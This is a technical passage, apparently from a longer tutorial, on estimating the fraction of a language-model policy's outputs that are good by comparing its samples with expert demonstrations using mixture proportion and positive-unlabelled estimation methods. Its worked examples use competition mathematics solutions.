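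The error is worst when few outputs are good. With β at 0.2, a true share of 0.1 gives a κ* of 0.28, nearly three times the true value, while a true share of 0.9 gives 0.92. If β stayed fixed, κ* would still rise and fall with α, but only 80% as much. There is little reason to expect β to stay fixed while the policy is being trained to score well on a reward model.

Even with this bias, κ* is an upper limit, so a low value is informative. If κ* is 0.15, at most 15% of the policy's outputs are good. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2016) derives which shares are consistent with the data when some of the demonstrations are bad too. If only a fraction c of them are good, and the bad ones are distributed like the policy's bad outputs, then α can be at most cκ*. κ* is still an upper limit in that case, but it exceeds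 the true share even when β is zero. If the true share is 0.6 and 90% of the demonstrations are good, for example, κ* is then 0.67.

### What irreducibility asks of a policy

Mansouri and Ben-David list several conditions that make κ* equal to α, along with the papers that rely on them. The weakest is *irreducibility*, the condition that β = 0.

The strictest is *separability*, which requires that no good output looks like a bad one to the classifier. What the classifier can detect would then settle, for every output, whether it is good. That is close to having a checker. (Some papers use the same word for a looser condition, so the definition needs checking.)

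An *anchor set* A is a set of outputs that are always good, with P₊(A) above zero and P₋(A) equal to zero. It needs to include only some of the good outputs. In the first version of the example, full proofs were an anchor set, even though solutions that cited a theorem could be good or bad.

Irreducibility holds if some choice of A can bring P₋(A)/P₊(A) arbitrarily close to zero, even without an anchor set. This could happen with a numerical score if the ratio of bad to good outputs fell towards zero near the top of the scale but never reached it.

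When outputs are treated as complete texts, the policy always satisfies even separability, because each text either meets the intended standard or doesn't. But an estimator relies on a classifier, which treats many different texts as equivalent. Merging outputs into broader kinds leaves fewer sets A to search, so the smallest ratio can only stay the same or rise. In the example, a classifier that could detect the hidden errors would split the full proofs into sound and unsound ones, and κ* would fall back to 0.60. Irreducibility therefore depends on both the policy and the classifier.

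Zhu and colleagues restate the condition in a way that is easier to judge. The highest value of P(good | x) is α/κ*, so irreducibility holds only if some outputs are certain to be good, or arbitrarily close to certain. In the second version of the example, solutions with a full proof are the most likely to be good. They make up 0.34 of all outputs, and sound ones make up 0.30, so 88% of them are good, which matches α/κ* = 0.60/0.68. A developer can apply the same test to a real policy by considering how sure one could be that an output of any given kind is good, based on everything the classifier can detect. If the highest answer for any kind is 90%, the estimate is a ninth too high.

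The same point applies to a discriminator's scores, because the ratio P_π/P_E at an output is (1 − D*)/D*, which is smallest where the score is highest. Full proofs in the first version score 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625, so their ratio is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, as before. The estimate therefore depends on the outputs that the reward model scores highest, which reinforcement learning makes more common whether or not they are good.

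#### Does a failing policy ever look like this?

To believe that κ* equals α, one has to name, or at least find plausible, a kind of output that includes some good outputs but none of the policy's bad ones. In mathematics, outputs with a correct final answer don't qualify if the standard is a valid proof, because models sometimes reach the right answer by an invalid argument, as *The Open Proof Corpus* found. Formal proofs accepted by a proof checker qualify, provided that they prove the right statement. But if A is the set of such proofs, P_π(A)/P_E(A) equals α only if they are as common among the demonstrations as among the policy's good outputs, and experts seldom write formal proofs. For an essay or a research plan, it is hard to think of any candidate.

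Zhu and colleagues describe applications in which irreducibility fails, and two of them resemble the problem with policy outputs. One is marketing, where the aim is to estimate what fraction of a population will buy a product, given data on past buyers. No list of facts about a customer makes a purchase certain, so P(buys | x) stays below 1 for every x. Convincing wrong answers keep P(good | x) below 1 in the same way, because whatever features the classifier uses, some failures have them too.

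Their other case is the detection of radioactive caesium. Background radiation covers a wider range of energies than the source does, so every energy that the source emits also occurs in the background. A policy's failures may well be more varied than its successes, since there are more ways to be wrong than to be right. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives a rule for the case where good and bad outputs each have a bell-shaped distribution, with different averages. Irreducibility holds if the good outputs' variance is no smaller than the bad outputs'. (Blanchard and colleagues print this inequality the other way round in one sentence, but their own worked example agrees with the rule.)

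If the bad outputs are more spread out, the size of the bias depends on the distance between the averages. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 1 among good outputs and 1.5 among bad ones, and α is 0.6. Working out the smallest ratio gives:

| Distance between the averages | β | κ* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

So irreducibility can fail harmlessly. A classifier that separates good outputs from bad ones well leaves β small, even if it isn't exactly zero, and in practice the size of β is what matters.

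Unlabelled data can't show whether the bad part is irreducible. Yao and colleagues point out that checking this would take a sample of bad outputs, which is missing. The unlabelled data are always consistent with irreducibility, even when it is false, because for any two different distributions P_E and P_π, there is exactly one way to split P_π so that the bad part is irreducible.

One can still argue for assuming irreducibility. Blanchard and colleagues study two samples that each contain some of the other's class, and they prove that the irreducible split is the only one that meets four reasonable requirements. The rule must work for every pair of different distributions, treat the two samples alike, give answers that don't jump when the mixing changes slightly, and return the same components when they are only slightly mixed. This convention is hard to improve on, but it suits problems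 where nothing else defines the other component. Here the intended standard determines which outputs are bad, and the bad outputs may include many that resemble good ones.

### How much data the estimate needs

Even if β is zero, nothing guarantees a good estimate from a realistic number of samples. Blanchard, Lee and Scott constructed an estimator that converges to κ* for any two distributions. They also proved that no procedure can give a useful lower confidence limit on the good share that is valid for all distributions, even when irreducibility holds. (Their theorem concerns an upper limit on the share of novelties, which is the bad share here.) The only exception they allow is when the good outputs contain no arbitrarily rare kinds. If an estimator had a guaranteed rate of convergence, subtracting the largest possible error from the estimate would give such a limit. Since that is impossible,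 convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

The reason is that the outputs that determine α may be very rare. Take the second version of the example, where κ* was 0.68, and suppose that one good solution in a thousand uses an unusual method that never appears in a bad solution. Now β is zero and κ* is 0.60. But a sample of 1,000 demonstrations contains about one such solution, so it looks just like a sample from a policy with a κ* of 0.68. Measuring the ratio on these rare solutions to within about 10% would take at least 100 demonstrations of the unusual method, and so 100,000 demonstrations in all. The developer would also have to know which method to look for.

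An anchor set is enough to give a rate. Blanchard and colleagues assume that some region contains good outputs and no bad ones, and that the family of sets the estimator searches includes one that fits inside it. With m demonstrations and n policy samples, the estimator's error is then, with high probability, below a constant times

√(log m / m) + √(log n / n).

Increasing the number of samples of each kind from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces this bound by a factor of about eight. Policy samples are easy to generate, so the number of demonstrations is usually the limiting factor. The constant depends on the two distributions, and the theorem holds only for large enough samples, so a lot of data is still needed when the anchor set is rare.

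With high probability, this estimator is never below κ*. In that case, its sampling error and the bias from β both raise the estimate. Other estimators can err in either direction.

### Grading one kind of output

The ways around irreducibility all need extra information. Zhu and colleagues show that it is enough to know how likely an output is to be good within some part of the range. Take any set of outputs A that includes good ones, and let s be the highest value of P(good | x) within it. Then

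α = s × (smallest ratio P_π/P_E within A).

When s = 1 and A covers all the good outputs, this is irreducibility again. When A is a single kind of output, it is Bayes' rule. In the second version of the example, a mathematician could grade some of the policy's full proofs, find that 88% are sound, and multiply by the ratio of 0.68 to get 0.60. The mathematician could also use solutions that cite a theorem, since 79% of them are good and multiplying by their ratio of 0.76 again gives 0.60.

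This method requires grading, and it isn't obviously better than grading a random sample of policy outputs. If the ratio is known exactly, grading 100 full proofs gives α with a standard error of 0.022, compared with 0.049 for grading 100 random policy outputs. But the calculation also requires representative demonstrations, and enough of them to measure the ratio, while a random sample requires neither.

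A developer who knows only that at most 95% of the full proofs are sound can still reduce the bias. Zhu and colleagues would throw away 5% of the policy's full proofs at random, estimate κ* from the remaining samples and multiply the result by the fraction of samples kept. In the example this gives 0.65, which is closer to 0.60 than the original 0.68. They prove that any valid upper limit on P(good | x) gives a result between α and κ*, so it can't make the bias worse, but a limit that is too low can. If the developer wrongly believes that at most 80% of the full proofs are sound, the estimate is 0.54.

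They tested the method with four existing estimators on ten test cases whose data violated irreducibility by design, and it reduced the average error in 38 of the 40 combinations. In one group of tests, on four benchmark datasets, however, the labelled sample was nearly as large as the unlabelled one, and its share of positives was within 0.013 of the share to be estimated. Counting the positives in the labelled sample would have been more accurate than any of the estimators. The method makes more sense when the available labels come from a different population or cover only some kinds of output, because a plain count would then be misleading. Yao and colleagues propose an alternative, regrouping, which needs no labels but is meant to reduce the bias rather than remove it.

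### Two signals that fail independently

A different condition can identify α even when no outputs are certain to be good. In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026) assume that each output comes with two measurements that are independent within each class, good or bad. They treat the general problem, where both samples mix good and bad outputs. When one sample is purely good, as with representative demonstrations, the measurements need to be independent only among the bad outputs.

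The method goes back to the table at the start of this section. Each candidate share t leaves a remainder, (P_π − tP_E)/(1 − t), and at the true share the remainder is P₋. If two signals u and v are independent among bad outputs, then in the correct remainder the average of their product equals the product of their averages. For most other values of t, the remainder is a mixture in which the two are related. Multiplying out the fractions gives a condition on t that contains only averages over the two samples:

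(1 − t)(E_π[uv] − tE_E[uv]) = (E_π[u] − tE_E[u])(E_π[v] − tE_E[v]).

Here E_π is an average over policy samples and E_E one over demonstrations. The equation is quadratic in t.

As an example, let u be 1 if another model, working alone, gets the same final answer, and v be 1 if a judge who reads the argument with the final answer removed finds no gap. Among good solutions, 90% pass the first test, 80% the second and 75% both. The two are related there, which does no harm. Among bad solutions, 50% pass the first, 40% the second and 20% both, which is just what independence implies. With α = 0.6, the policy's solutions pass at rates of 74%, 64% and 53%. Putting these numbers into the equation gives

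0.03t² − 0.112t + 0.0564 = 0,

whose solutions are 0.6 and 3.13. Only the first can be a share. Here κ* would be 0.53/0.75, or 0.71, because even solutions that pass both tests are sometimes wrong. (When both solutions are possible shares, Hirose and colleagues suggest solving again with a different function of the signals and keeping the value that fits both times.)

#### What the two signals would have to be

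The share can be recovered only if both signals differ on average between good and bad outputs, which is easy to arrange. It is harder to make the signals independent among the bad outputs, because a wrong answer that looks good on one signal must then be no more likely than any other wrong answer to look good on the second.

Two language models used as judges are poor candidates, since a fluent but mistaken argument is likely to convince both. Even the pair in the example is doubtful, because a common misconception leads many models to the same wrong answer and also makes for a plausible argument. If 25% of bad solutions pass both tests instead of 20%, which is a correlation of about 0.2, the equation gives 0.69 instead of 0.60. A mild dependence therefore brings back much of the bias that the method was meant to remove.

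Differences in question difficulty can also make the signals dependent. If wrong answers to easy questions look better on every measure than wrong answers to hard ones, the signals will be correlated over the whole set even if they are independent for each question. For this case, Hirose and colleagues give a second version of the condition, which requires independence only among bad outputs that share a value of a third variable, such as difficulty. Using this version means estimating the signals' averages at each value of that variable by regression on the same unlabelled samples.

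With 2,000 samples of each kind, and data altered so that irreducibility failed and independence held, the basic method had a lower average error than three standard estimators in all four test cases. On simulated bell-shaped data its error was 0.013, against 0.027 for the best of the others. On the Dry Bean dataset the advantage was slight, 0.025 against 0.029. The researchers also looked for independent pairs of measurements in unaltered data. A breast cancer dataset had more than 80 for either choice of negative class, while Dry Bean had two for one choice and four for the other. Average errors with these pairs ranged from 0.018 to 0.050. But the researchers found the pairs by testing labelled data, which a developer with no labelled bad outputs can't do.

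#### Testing the condition without labels

Unlike irreducibility, this condition can be refuted with unlabelled data. The equation ensures only that the two signals are uncorrelated in the remainder, whereas independence means that knowing one gives no information about the other. Hirose and colleagues solve for the share, then test whether the signals are dependent in the resulting remainder, using a statistic that detects every kind of dependence. They also correct for the share being an estimate.

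The test works only if the signals take more than two values. Two yes-or-no signals are independent whenever they are uncorrelated, so the solution to the equation always passes. The example above would pass whether the correlation was 0.2 or zero. A developer who wants to use the test should keep the judges' numerical ratings rather than reducing them to pass or fail.

In simulations with two mixed samples, whose positive shares were 0.8 and 0.2, the test wrongly rejected true independence about 4% of the time, against a target of 5%. When the signals had a correlation of 0.2 within the class, the test detected it in 57% of trials with 500 observations per sample, 92% with 1,000 and 99% with 2,000. The version with a third variable needs more data. Passing the test with a few hundred observations per sample is therefore weak evidence of independence, and trying many pairs of signals until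 one passes weakens it further.

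## Making the demonstrations comparable with the policy's good outputs

An estimator of κ* uses only demonstrations and policy samples, so it measures how much of the demonstrators' distribution the policy reproduces. This equals the fraction of the policy's outputs that are good if the bad outputs are irreducible and the demonstrations are representative (P_E = P₊). If the policy's good outputs are distributed differently from the demonstrations, the estimate can be far too low, and more data won't fix this.

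### A good policy with different habits

In another version of the example with three kinds of competition solution, the demonstrations are still split evenly between citing a theorem and proving the step, but 90% of the policy's good solutions cite a theorem and 10% give a full proof. All of its bad solutions skip the step, so irreducibility holds perfectly. The good share is 0.6.

| Kind of solution | Demonstrations | Policy's good outputs | Policy's bad outputs | All policy outputs | Ratio P_π/P_E |
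|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a theorem | 50% | 90% | 0% | 54% | 1.08 |
| Proves the step | 50% | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0.12 |
| Skips the step | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% | – |

κ* is the smallest ratio, 0.12, which is a fifth of the true share. To contain a 0.6 share of P_E, the policy would have to prove the step in 30% of its solutions, and it does so in 6%. The estimator can match only another 6% of solutions that cite a theorem to the demonstrations. It leaves the remaining 48%, all of them correct, in the same group as the solutions that skip the step.

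When no bad output resembles a demonstration, κ* equals α times the largest share of P₊ that P_E can make up, which here is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. κ* is therefore an upper limit on α only if the demonstrations are representative. Bad outputs that do resemble demonstrations raise the estimate and can cancel the error from unrepresentative demonstrations, so a plausible estimate is not evidence that either error is small.

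A developer who wants the policy to imitate the experts may accept 0.12, since it is an upper limit on how much of the policy's output could pass as a sample of the experts' work. But the figure is wrong if an output only has to be correct to count as good.

### Coarser features can only raise κ*

If the classifier can't tell a cited theorem from a full proof, the first two rows merge. The merged row then contains all of the demonstrations and 60% of the policy's outputs, so κ* is 0.60, the correct value. If the classifier can't tell any of the three kinds apart, the two samples look identical and κ* is 1.

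Like merging, summarising the outputs never lowers κ*, whatever procedure we use. Suppose P_π contains a share t of P_E, so that P_π = tP_E + (1 − t)R for some remainder R. If we summarise every demonstration and policy output with the same procedure, the policy's summaries still contain a share t of summarised demonstrations, and the rest are summaries from R. Every share that was possible before is still possible, so κ*, the largest one, can't fall. The argument also covers procedures with some randomness, such as a language model that writes a description of each output.

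In the table, a merged kind's ratio is the average of the separate ratios, weighted by how common each kind is among the demonstrations: 0.5 × 1.08 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.60.

The same samples can therefore give different estimates depending on the features. Merging full proofs with proofs that skip steps, which is the wrong pair to merge, gives 0.92. Nothing in the unlabelled data shows that 0.60 is the right figure, so someone who tries several sets of features and keeps the most believable estimate is in effect choosing the answer.

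Jain and colleagues prove in their 2016 paper that κ* doesn't change when each output is replaced by its score from an ideal classifier trained to separate the two samples. This merges only outputs with equal scores, which have equal ratios, so it averages equal numbers. The scores don't have to be calibrated, as long as they rank outputs in the right order. The estimator then has to handle only one number per output, but using scores doesn't correct for unrepresentative demonstrations. If the classifier reads raw text, its score carries over every difference in style.

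#### Why raw text drives the estimate towards zero

Small differences in wording between the experts and the policy can multiply until κ* is far below α. Suppose that every output of the policy is good, so α is 1, and that writing a solution involves 100 independent choices between two equivalent wordings. If experts pick the first wording 50% of the time and the policy picks it 45% of the time, the ratio of the policy's probability to the experts' is 0.9 for each choice. For a text with the first wording in all 100 places, the ratio is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and κ* can be no higher than that.

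No real sample will contain such a text, since experts write one about once in 10³⁰ attempts. But a classifier can still find a set of solutions with a low ratio by counting how often each one uses the first wording. Experts use it in 60 or more of the 100 places in 2.8% of their solutions, and the policy does so in 0.18% of its own, so the ratio for that set is 0.06. With 1,000 samples from each, the set contains about 28 demonstrations and two policy outputs, a difference an estimator can easily detect. In real text the choices depend on one another, so the ratio falls more slowly with each choice, but there are also many more choices.

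If the demonstrations and the policy's outputs differ in style, an estimate from raw text may look reasonable only because the classifier is too weak to detect the difference. The estimate will drop when someone trains a stronger classifier.

### Features that keep quality and drop style

The usual remedy is to run the estimator on features of the outputs instead of the outputs themselves. κ* equals α if the features meet two conditions:

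- Good outputs have the same distribution of features whether an expert or the policy wrote them.
- Some values of the features occur among good outputs and never, or almost never, among bad ones.

These conditions conflict because discarding detail makes the first easier to meet and the second harder. A single feature that recorded whether the output is good would meet both, but such a feature would itself be a checker.

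In VARL, which multiplies a verifier's reward by a discriminator's score, Damani and colleagues reduce each output with what they call a feature map before the discriminator reads it. For bug fixing, the map removes the policy's written reasoning and leaves the fixed program. This step is essential there because the human fixes come without reasoning. If the policy's reasoning had stayed in, none of its outputs would have looked like a demonstration, and κ* would have been zero. For arithmetic puzzles, the map extracts the submitted files. For stories, a language model writes a compressed description of the plot, style and tone.

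Their discriminator is meant to teach style, though, so the map keeps tone on purpose. Someone estimating the share of good stories would drop tone and keep, say, whether the plot is coherent and whether the story answers the prompt. The discriminator alone did not make bug fixes more accurate, and Damani and colleagues reason that if correctness were easy to learn from the demonstrations, the discriminator would have served as a verifier. A proportion of good edits estimated from its scores would mostly reflect how human the edits look.

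Features can also come from a language model judge that grades every output against written questions about quality. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good solutions, whoever wrote them, and 20% of bad ones. With α = 0.6, it passes 62% of the policy's solutions, so κ* is 0.62/0.90 = 0.69, which exceeds α by 0.09 because some bad solutions pass.

Now suppose the judge is also biased towards the experts' tidier writing and passes 98% of the demonstrations. κ* becomes 0.62/0.98 = 0.63, which is closer to the truth only because the two errors partly cancel. If the judge is also biased against the policy's style and passes just 70% of its good solutions, κ* falls to 0.51. It therefore helps to strip formatting before judging, and to ask the judge narrow questions, such as whether each step follows from earlier ones, rather than for an overall impression.

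### Changing the positives instead

A developer can also leave the features unchanged and have a language model rewrite each demonstration in the policy's style. This removes differences in phrasing and layout but not in approach. In the table above, if the rewriter preserved every argument, the demonstrations would still be split evenly between citing and proving, and κ* would stay at 0.12.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. If one in twenty rewritten solutions loses a necessary step, at most 95% of the demonstrations are good. Rewritten text has its own stylistic patterns too, which a classifier may recognise as easily as the original ones.

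Sending the policy's outputs through the same rewriter solves that last problem, and the rule about summaries then guarantees that κ* doesn't fall. But κ* may rise too far, because a capable rewriter will correct some mistakes even without instructions to do so. If it repairs a quarter of the bad solutions, the good share of the rewritten outputs is 0.70, and an otherwise perfect estimator would return that figure.

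The surest way to get representative positives is to take them from the policy. Graders read a random sample of its outputs, and the ones they mark good are a sample from P₊, apart from grading mistakes. But the fraction they mark good already estimates the share of the policy's outputs that are good, so a separate estimator adds little.

Positives of this kind are still useful for training the reward model, and they can serve as the positive sample for later batches until training changes what the policy's good outputs look like. But they take far more expert time than existing demonstrations, especially for long proofs or research plans, where an expert may need an hour for each.

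### Demonstrations that are not all good

A true share of 0.60 is estimated as 0.67 if only 90% of the demonstrations are good and the rest are distributed like the policy's bad outputs.

Jain and colleagues show how to recover both numbers, the good share α and the purity c of the demonstrations, by asking the question in both directions. Let κ′ be the counterpart of κ*, the largest share of P_π that P_E could contain. In the example, κ′ is the ratio among outputs that are certainly bad, which make up 10% of the demonstrations and 40% of the policy's outputs, so it is 0.25. Then

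c = (1 − κ′) / (1 − κ*κ′) and α = cκ*.

If κ* = 0.667 and κ′ = 0.25, then c = 0.90 and α = 0.60. In practice, one estimates κ* and κ′ by running the same estimator twice, swapping the two samples the second time.

They tested this on twelve public datasets with their estimator AlphaMax, with and without the correction. On the Gas dataset, with a true share of 0.397 and 75% purity, the formula predicts that the uncorrected estimate will be 0.13 too high. The measured error was 0.137, and the correction reduced it to 0.009. Averaged over all twelve datasets, the two versions had about equal errors with pure positives (0.05) and at 95% purity (0.06). At 75% purity, the average error was 0.13 without the correction and 0.09 with it, but the correction helped on only seven of the twelve datasets. The corrected estimates had the largest errors on Concrete (0.27) and Wine (0.35), where a classifier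 could barely tell the two samples apart.

The correction therefore seems worthwhile when impurity is substantial and the classes are fairly distinct. It needs irreducibility in both directions, so there must also be a kind of bad output that no good output resembles. It also assumes that the bad demonstrations look like the policy's bad outputs, which is doubtful because experts make slips and leave things out, while a language model's errors are often fluent and complete.

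Bad demonstrations that are unlike anything the policy produces have the opposite effect. Suppose that 3% of the answers scraped from a forum consist only of a link to another page, and the policy never answers that way. The ratio for those answers is zero, and so is κ*. The same would happen with a kind of *good* answer that the policy never gives. Because κ* is a minimum over all kinds of output, a single unusual kind can determine it, so it helps to read a sample of the highest-scoring demonstrations and remove such groups before estimating anything.

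#### Treating the demonstrations as the mixture

Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, deal with impure demonstrations during training and don't try to measure their purity. They treat the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture and the policy's samples as the known class. A fraction a of the demonstrations is supposed to match what the policy currently does, and the discriminator is trained to maximise

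min{0, E_E[log D] − a·E_π[log D]} + a·E_π[log(1 − D)].

The subtraction removes the matching fraction, leaving the demonstrations that the policy doesn't yet produce. The minimum with zero is needed because an average of log D can't be positive. The best discriminator is D* = 1 − a·p_π/p_E wherever this is above zero, so a demonstration scores lower the more often the policy produces something like it.

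Early in training, when the policy is poor, the subtraction mostly removes the poor demonstrations, so the reward steers the policy towards the better ones. Wang and colleagues describe the result as self-paced learning, in which the policy gradually covers more of the demonstrations, and report that it works on simulated robot tasks. But nothing in the loss measures quality by the intended standard, so once the policy reproduces the good demonstrations, those left over may well be the bad ones.

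They write the fraction as α, which can be confusing. Like κ′, it is a share of the *demonstrations*, so it can't be used as the share of policy outputs that are good.

### When only some good outputs get marked

Positives from the policy often come from users who press a thumbs-up button or accept a suggested edit. Such marks cost nothing, but users don't mark every good output, and some kinds are likelier to get a mark than others. In their survey, Bekker and Davis call the probability that a good output x gets marked its *propensity score*, e(x). The marked outputs then have the distribution

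p_marked(x) = e(x)·p₊(x) / ē,

where ē is the average propensity over all good outputs. If no bad output resembles a marked one, putting this distribution in place of P_E gives

κ* = α·ē / (highest value of e(x)).

The estimate is the true fraction multiplied by the ratio of the average propensity to the highest, so it is too low only when the propensity is uneven. If users mark few outputs, that does not in itself bias the estimate.

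Suppose a policy writes 1,000 solutions, of which 300 are good and short and 300 are good and long. Users mark 120 of the good short ones (40%) and 30 of the good long ones (10%). The marked set is 80% short, although only half of the good solutions are. The fraction of good solutions is 0.6, their average propensity to be marked is 0.25, and the highest propensity is 0.40, so κ* is 0.6 × 0.25/0.40 = 0.375.

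#### Weighting by propensity

If the propensities are known, weighting each marked output by 1/e(x) restores the balance. A short solution counts as 2.5 and a long one as 10, so the marked set represents 300 short solutions and 300 long ones. The weights also give α directly, since they sum to 600 and there are 1,000 outputs, which makes α 0.6. This doesn't require irreducibility, because the marked outputs came from the same pool whose share of good outputs we want to know.

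The same weights correct the training of a classifier. Bekker and Davis describe a scheme in which each unmarked output counts as one negative, and each marked output counts as 1/e(x) positives and 1 − 1/e(x) negatives. The second number is below zero, so the 120 marked short solutions contribute −180 negatives. This cancels the 180 good short solutions that were counted as negatives because they were unmarked. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), which introduced this weighting for unevenly marked data, reports better predictions than treating the marked positives as representative.

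A developer who sends 40% of short outputs and 10% of long ones to graders knows the propensities. With volunteer feedback, the developer has to estimate them, and an error in a small propensity can change the result a lot. If users mark 10% of good long solutions but the developer assumes 20%, the 30 marked ones count as 150 instead of 300, and the estimated share of good outputs falls to 0.45. Weighting can't correct for a kind of good output that users never mark. Users also mark bad outputs that persuade them, so some of the positives are bad.

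Often, a good output that looks doubtful is less likely to be marked than an obvious success. Bekker and Davis explain that when this happens, a classifier trained on marked against unmarked outputs still ranks them correctly by their probability of being good. But the ranking doesn't determine the share of good outputs, and the estimate of that share comes out too low because obvious successes are the most likely to be marked.

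#### Estimating within groups

When the propensities are unknown, they can't be recovered without an assumption about what they depend on. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) assumes they depend on only a few known attributes, such as length in the example. Among outputs of similar length, the marked ones are then representative of the good ones. If each group of similar outputs also contains some that are certain to be good, the propensities can be recovered from the data. The paper's method trains the classifier and a model of the propensities together. ImplicitRM, a method for training reward models, builds a model of selective feedback into the loss.

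Jain, Delano and colleagues (2020) use the same idea to estimate the share of good outputs in *Class Prior Estimation with Biased Positives and Unlabeled Examples*. They divide the outputs into clusters, estimate the share within each, and average the estimates, weighting each by the fraction of all unlabelled outputs that fall in that cluster. Suppose 100 of the 400 bad solutions in the example are short and 300 are long. The short group then has 400 solutions, 75% of them good, and the long group has 600, 50% of them good. The overall share is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.60.

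Clustering works with demonstrations too. In the table at the start of this section, each of the first two kinds forms a cluster in which everything is good. The third contains no demonstrations and adds nothing, so the estimated fraction of good outputs is 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60. Unlike merging, clustering lets the estimator use features that differ between groups, such as length, which is normally different for a cited argument and a full proof.

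The method assumes that the demonstrations and the policy's good outputs consist of the same clusters and differ only in how common each one is. It also assumes that the clusters do not overlap and that the bad outputs within each cluster are irreducible. A verbal habit that appears in every cluster violates the first assumption, so the method still needs features that leave out style.

The published algorithm finds the clusters automatically from the positives, choosing the number of clusters that makes them most compact and best separated. With text, this will tend to group answers by subject, which helps only if the demonstrations and the policy's outputs differ in subject. It is safer to look at how they differ first and choose the groups accordingly.

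Any such scheme counts good outputs as bad if they are of a kind missing from the demonstrations. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, which also adds up estimates over clusters of positives, warns that the total is then often too low. PULSNAR compares each cluster with all of the unlabelled data instead of only the nearby part, so it doesn't have to assign unlabelled outputs to clusters. But if two clusters are similar, the same outputs could count towards both.

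### Estimating the bad share instead

A policy trained by reinforcement learning may find good solutions that resemble no demonstration. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) allows for this by letting the good outputs change in any way, as long as the bad outputs stay the same.

Their method needs two unlabelled sets. The good outputs in the first must be distributed like the known positives, and the second is the set whose share is wanted. Both must have the same distribution of bad outputs, P₋. The share is then estimated as follows:

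1. Train a classifier on the known positives and the first unlabelled set, to estimate the probability that each output in that set is bad. This takes the first set's own good share, which an ordinary estimator can supply because the positives are representative there.
2. Keep each output in the first set with exactly that probability. The outputs kept are a sample from P₋.
3. Use an ordinary estimator to find how much of P₋ the second set contains. This is the bad share, 1 − α.

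In the opening example, all bad solutions skip the step, and 40% of the policy's outputs skip it. So the bad share is 0.4 and α is 0.6, no matter how much the policy's good solutions differ from the experts'.

Step 3 needs the reverse form of irreducibility, in which some bad outputs resemble no good ones. When this condition fails, the method overstates the bad share and so understates α. For example, if 5% of the good solutions legitimately skip the step because it is obvious, the method estimates the bad share as 0.43 and α as 0.57.

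For a reward model, the hard part is finding the first unlabelled set. A forum's unfiltered answers include good answers like the upvoted ones, but their bad answers contain people's mistakes rather than the policy's. An earlier checkpoint of the policy is a better candidate. Graders mark some of its good outputs, which they need to do only once. The rest of its outputs form the first unlabelled set, and the current policy's outputs form the second.

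Hammoudeh and Lowd gave their methods the true shares and tested how well they classified, so the results don't show how accurate an estimated share would be. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the known positives were 1s and 3s, the positives to be found were 5s and 7s, and the negatives were 0s and 2s. Their best method misclassified 3.1% of images, and ordinary PU learning misclassified 30.9%. Without any shift, ordinary PU learning did better than their methods. Their methods also improved when the first set contained fewer positives, because its negatives were then easier to identify. That is a reason to use an early checkpoint, taken when most outputs were still bad.

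The weak point of this approach is its assumption that bad outputs stay the same. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that if both classes can change arbitrarily, nothing can be learned without further data or assumptions. They also tested a case where both classes changed, training on spam and ordinary email from 2005 and testing on email from 2007. Their methods misclassified between 25% and 33% of messages, compared with about 41% for ordinary PU learning and 0.6% for a classifier trained on labelled messages from 2007. A policy's failures also change between checkpoints, because training removes the kinds that the reward model detects and leaves the kinds it misses.

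## Choosing and running an estimator

Once a developer has chosen features and demonstrations, estimating the good share is a numerical problem of computing one number from two samples. Most estimators estimate the maximum proportion κ*, so they recover α only under the conditions already described. They differ in how much data and compute they need and in which direction they tend to err.

The example with three kinds of competition solution is a convenient test. Half the demonstrations cite a theorem and the other half give a full proof. Of the policy's solutions, 38% cite a theorem, 30% give a full proof and 32% skip the step. Both α and κ* are 0.60, so a good estimator with unlimited data should return 0.60.

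### The average score of held-out demonstrations

The simplest estimator comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. It needs only a classifier trained to tell demonstrations from policy samples. If no bad output resembles a good one, the best classifier gives every demonstration the same score, 1/(1 + kα), where k is the number of policy samples per demonstration in the training data. Let s̄ be the average score of demonstrations that the classifier did not train on. Solving for the share gives

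α̂ = (1 − s̄) / (k·s̄).

With k = 1, an average score of 0.625 means a share of 0.60. (Elkan and Noto worked with a single sample in which some positives carry labels. This is the equivalent for two separate samples.)

In the example, some bad solutions also cite a theorem, so the best classifier gives full proofs a score of 0.625 and cited theorems 0.568. The average score is 0.597, which gives an estimate of 0.68. This estimate is too high even though irreducibility holds and the data are unlimited, because every good output that resembles a bad one lowers the average score. The formula also treats scores as accurate probabilities, so an undertrained classifier that scores everything near 0.5 gives an estimated share near 1.

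Jain and colleagues tested this estimator on twelve public datasets. When all the labelled examples were really positive, its error averaged 0.15, compared with 0.05 for AlphaMax. When only 75% of them were, its error averaged 0.40. On the Bank dataset, the true share was 0.095 and the average error was 0.241, so the estimates must have been mostly too high. The method takes no extra work once a classifier exists, but it is best used only as a rough check.

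### Subtracting the demonstrations' distribution

Three other estimators each subtract a share t of the demonstrations' distribution from the policy's, trying different values of t to find the largest that leaves a valid distribution.

#### Kernel mean matching

Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, do this without a classifier. They use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two outputs are, to turn each sample into a long list of averages. With λ = 1/(1 − t), the remainder is

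λP_π + (1 − λ)P_E,

so its averages follow directly from those of the two samples. The algorithm then measures how far this remainder is from the nearest real distribution over the sampled outputs.

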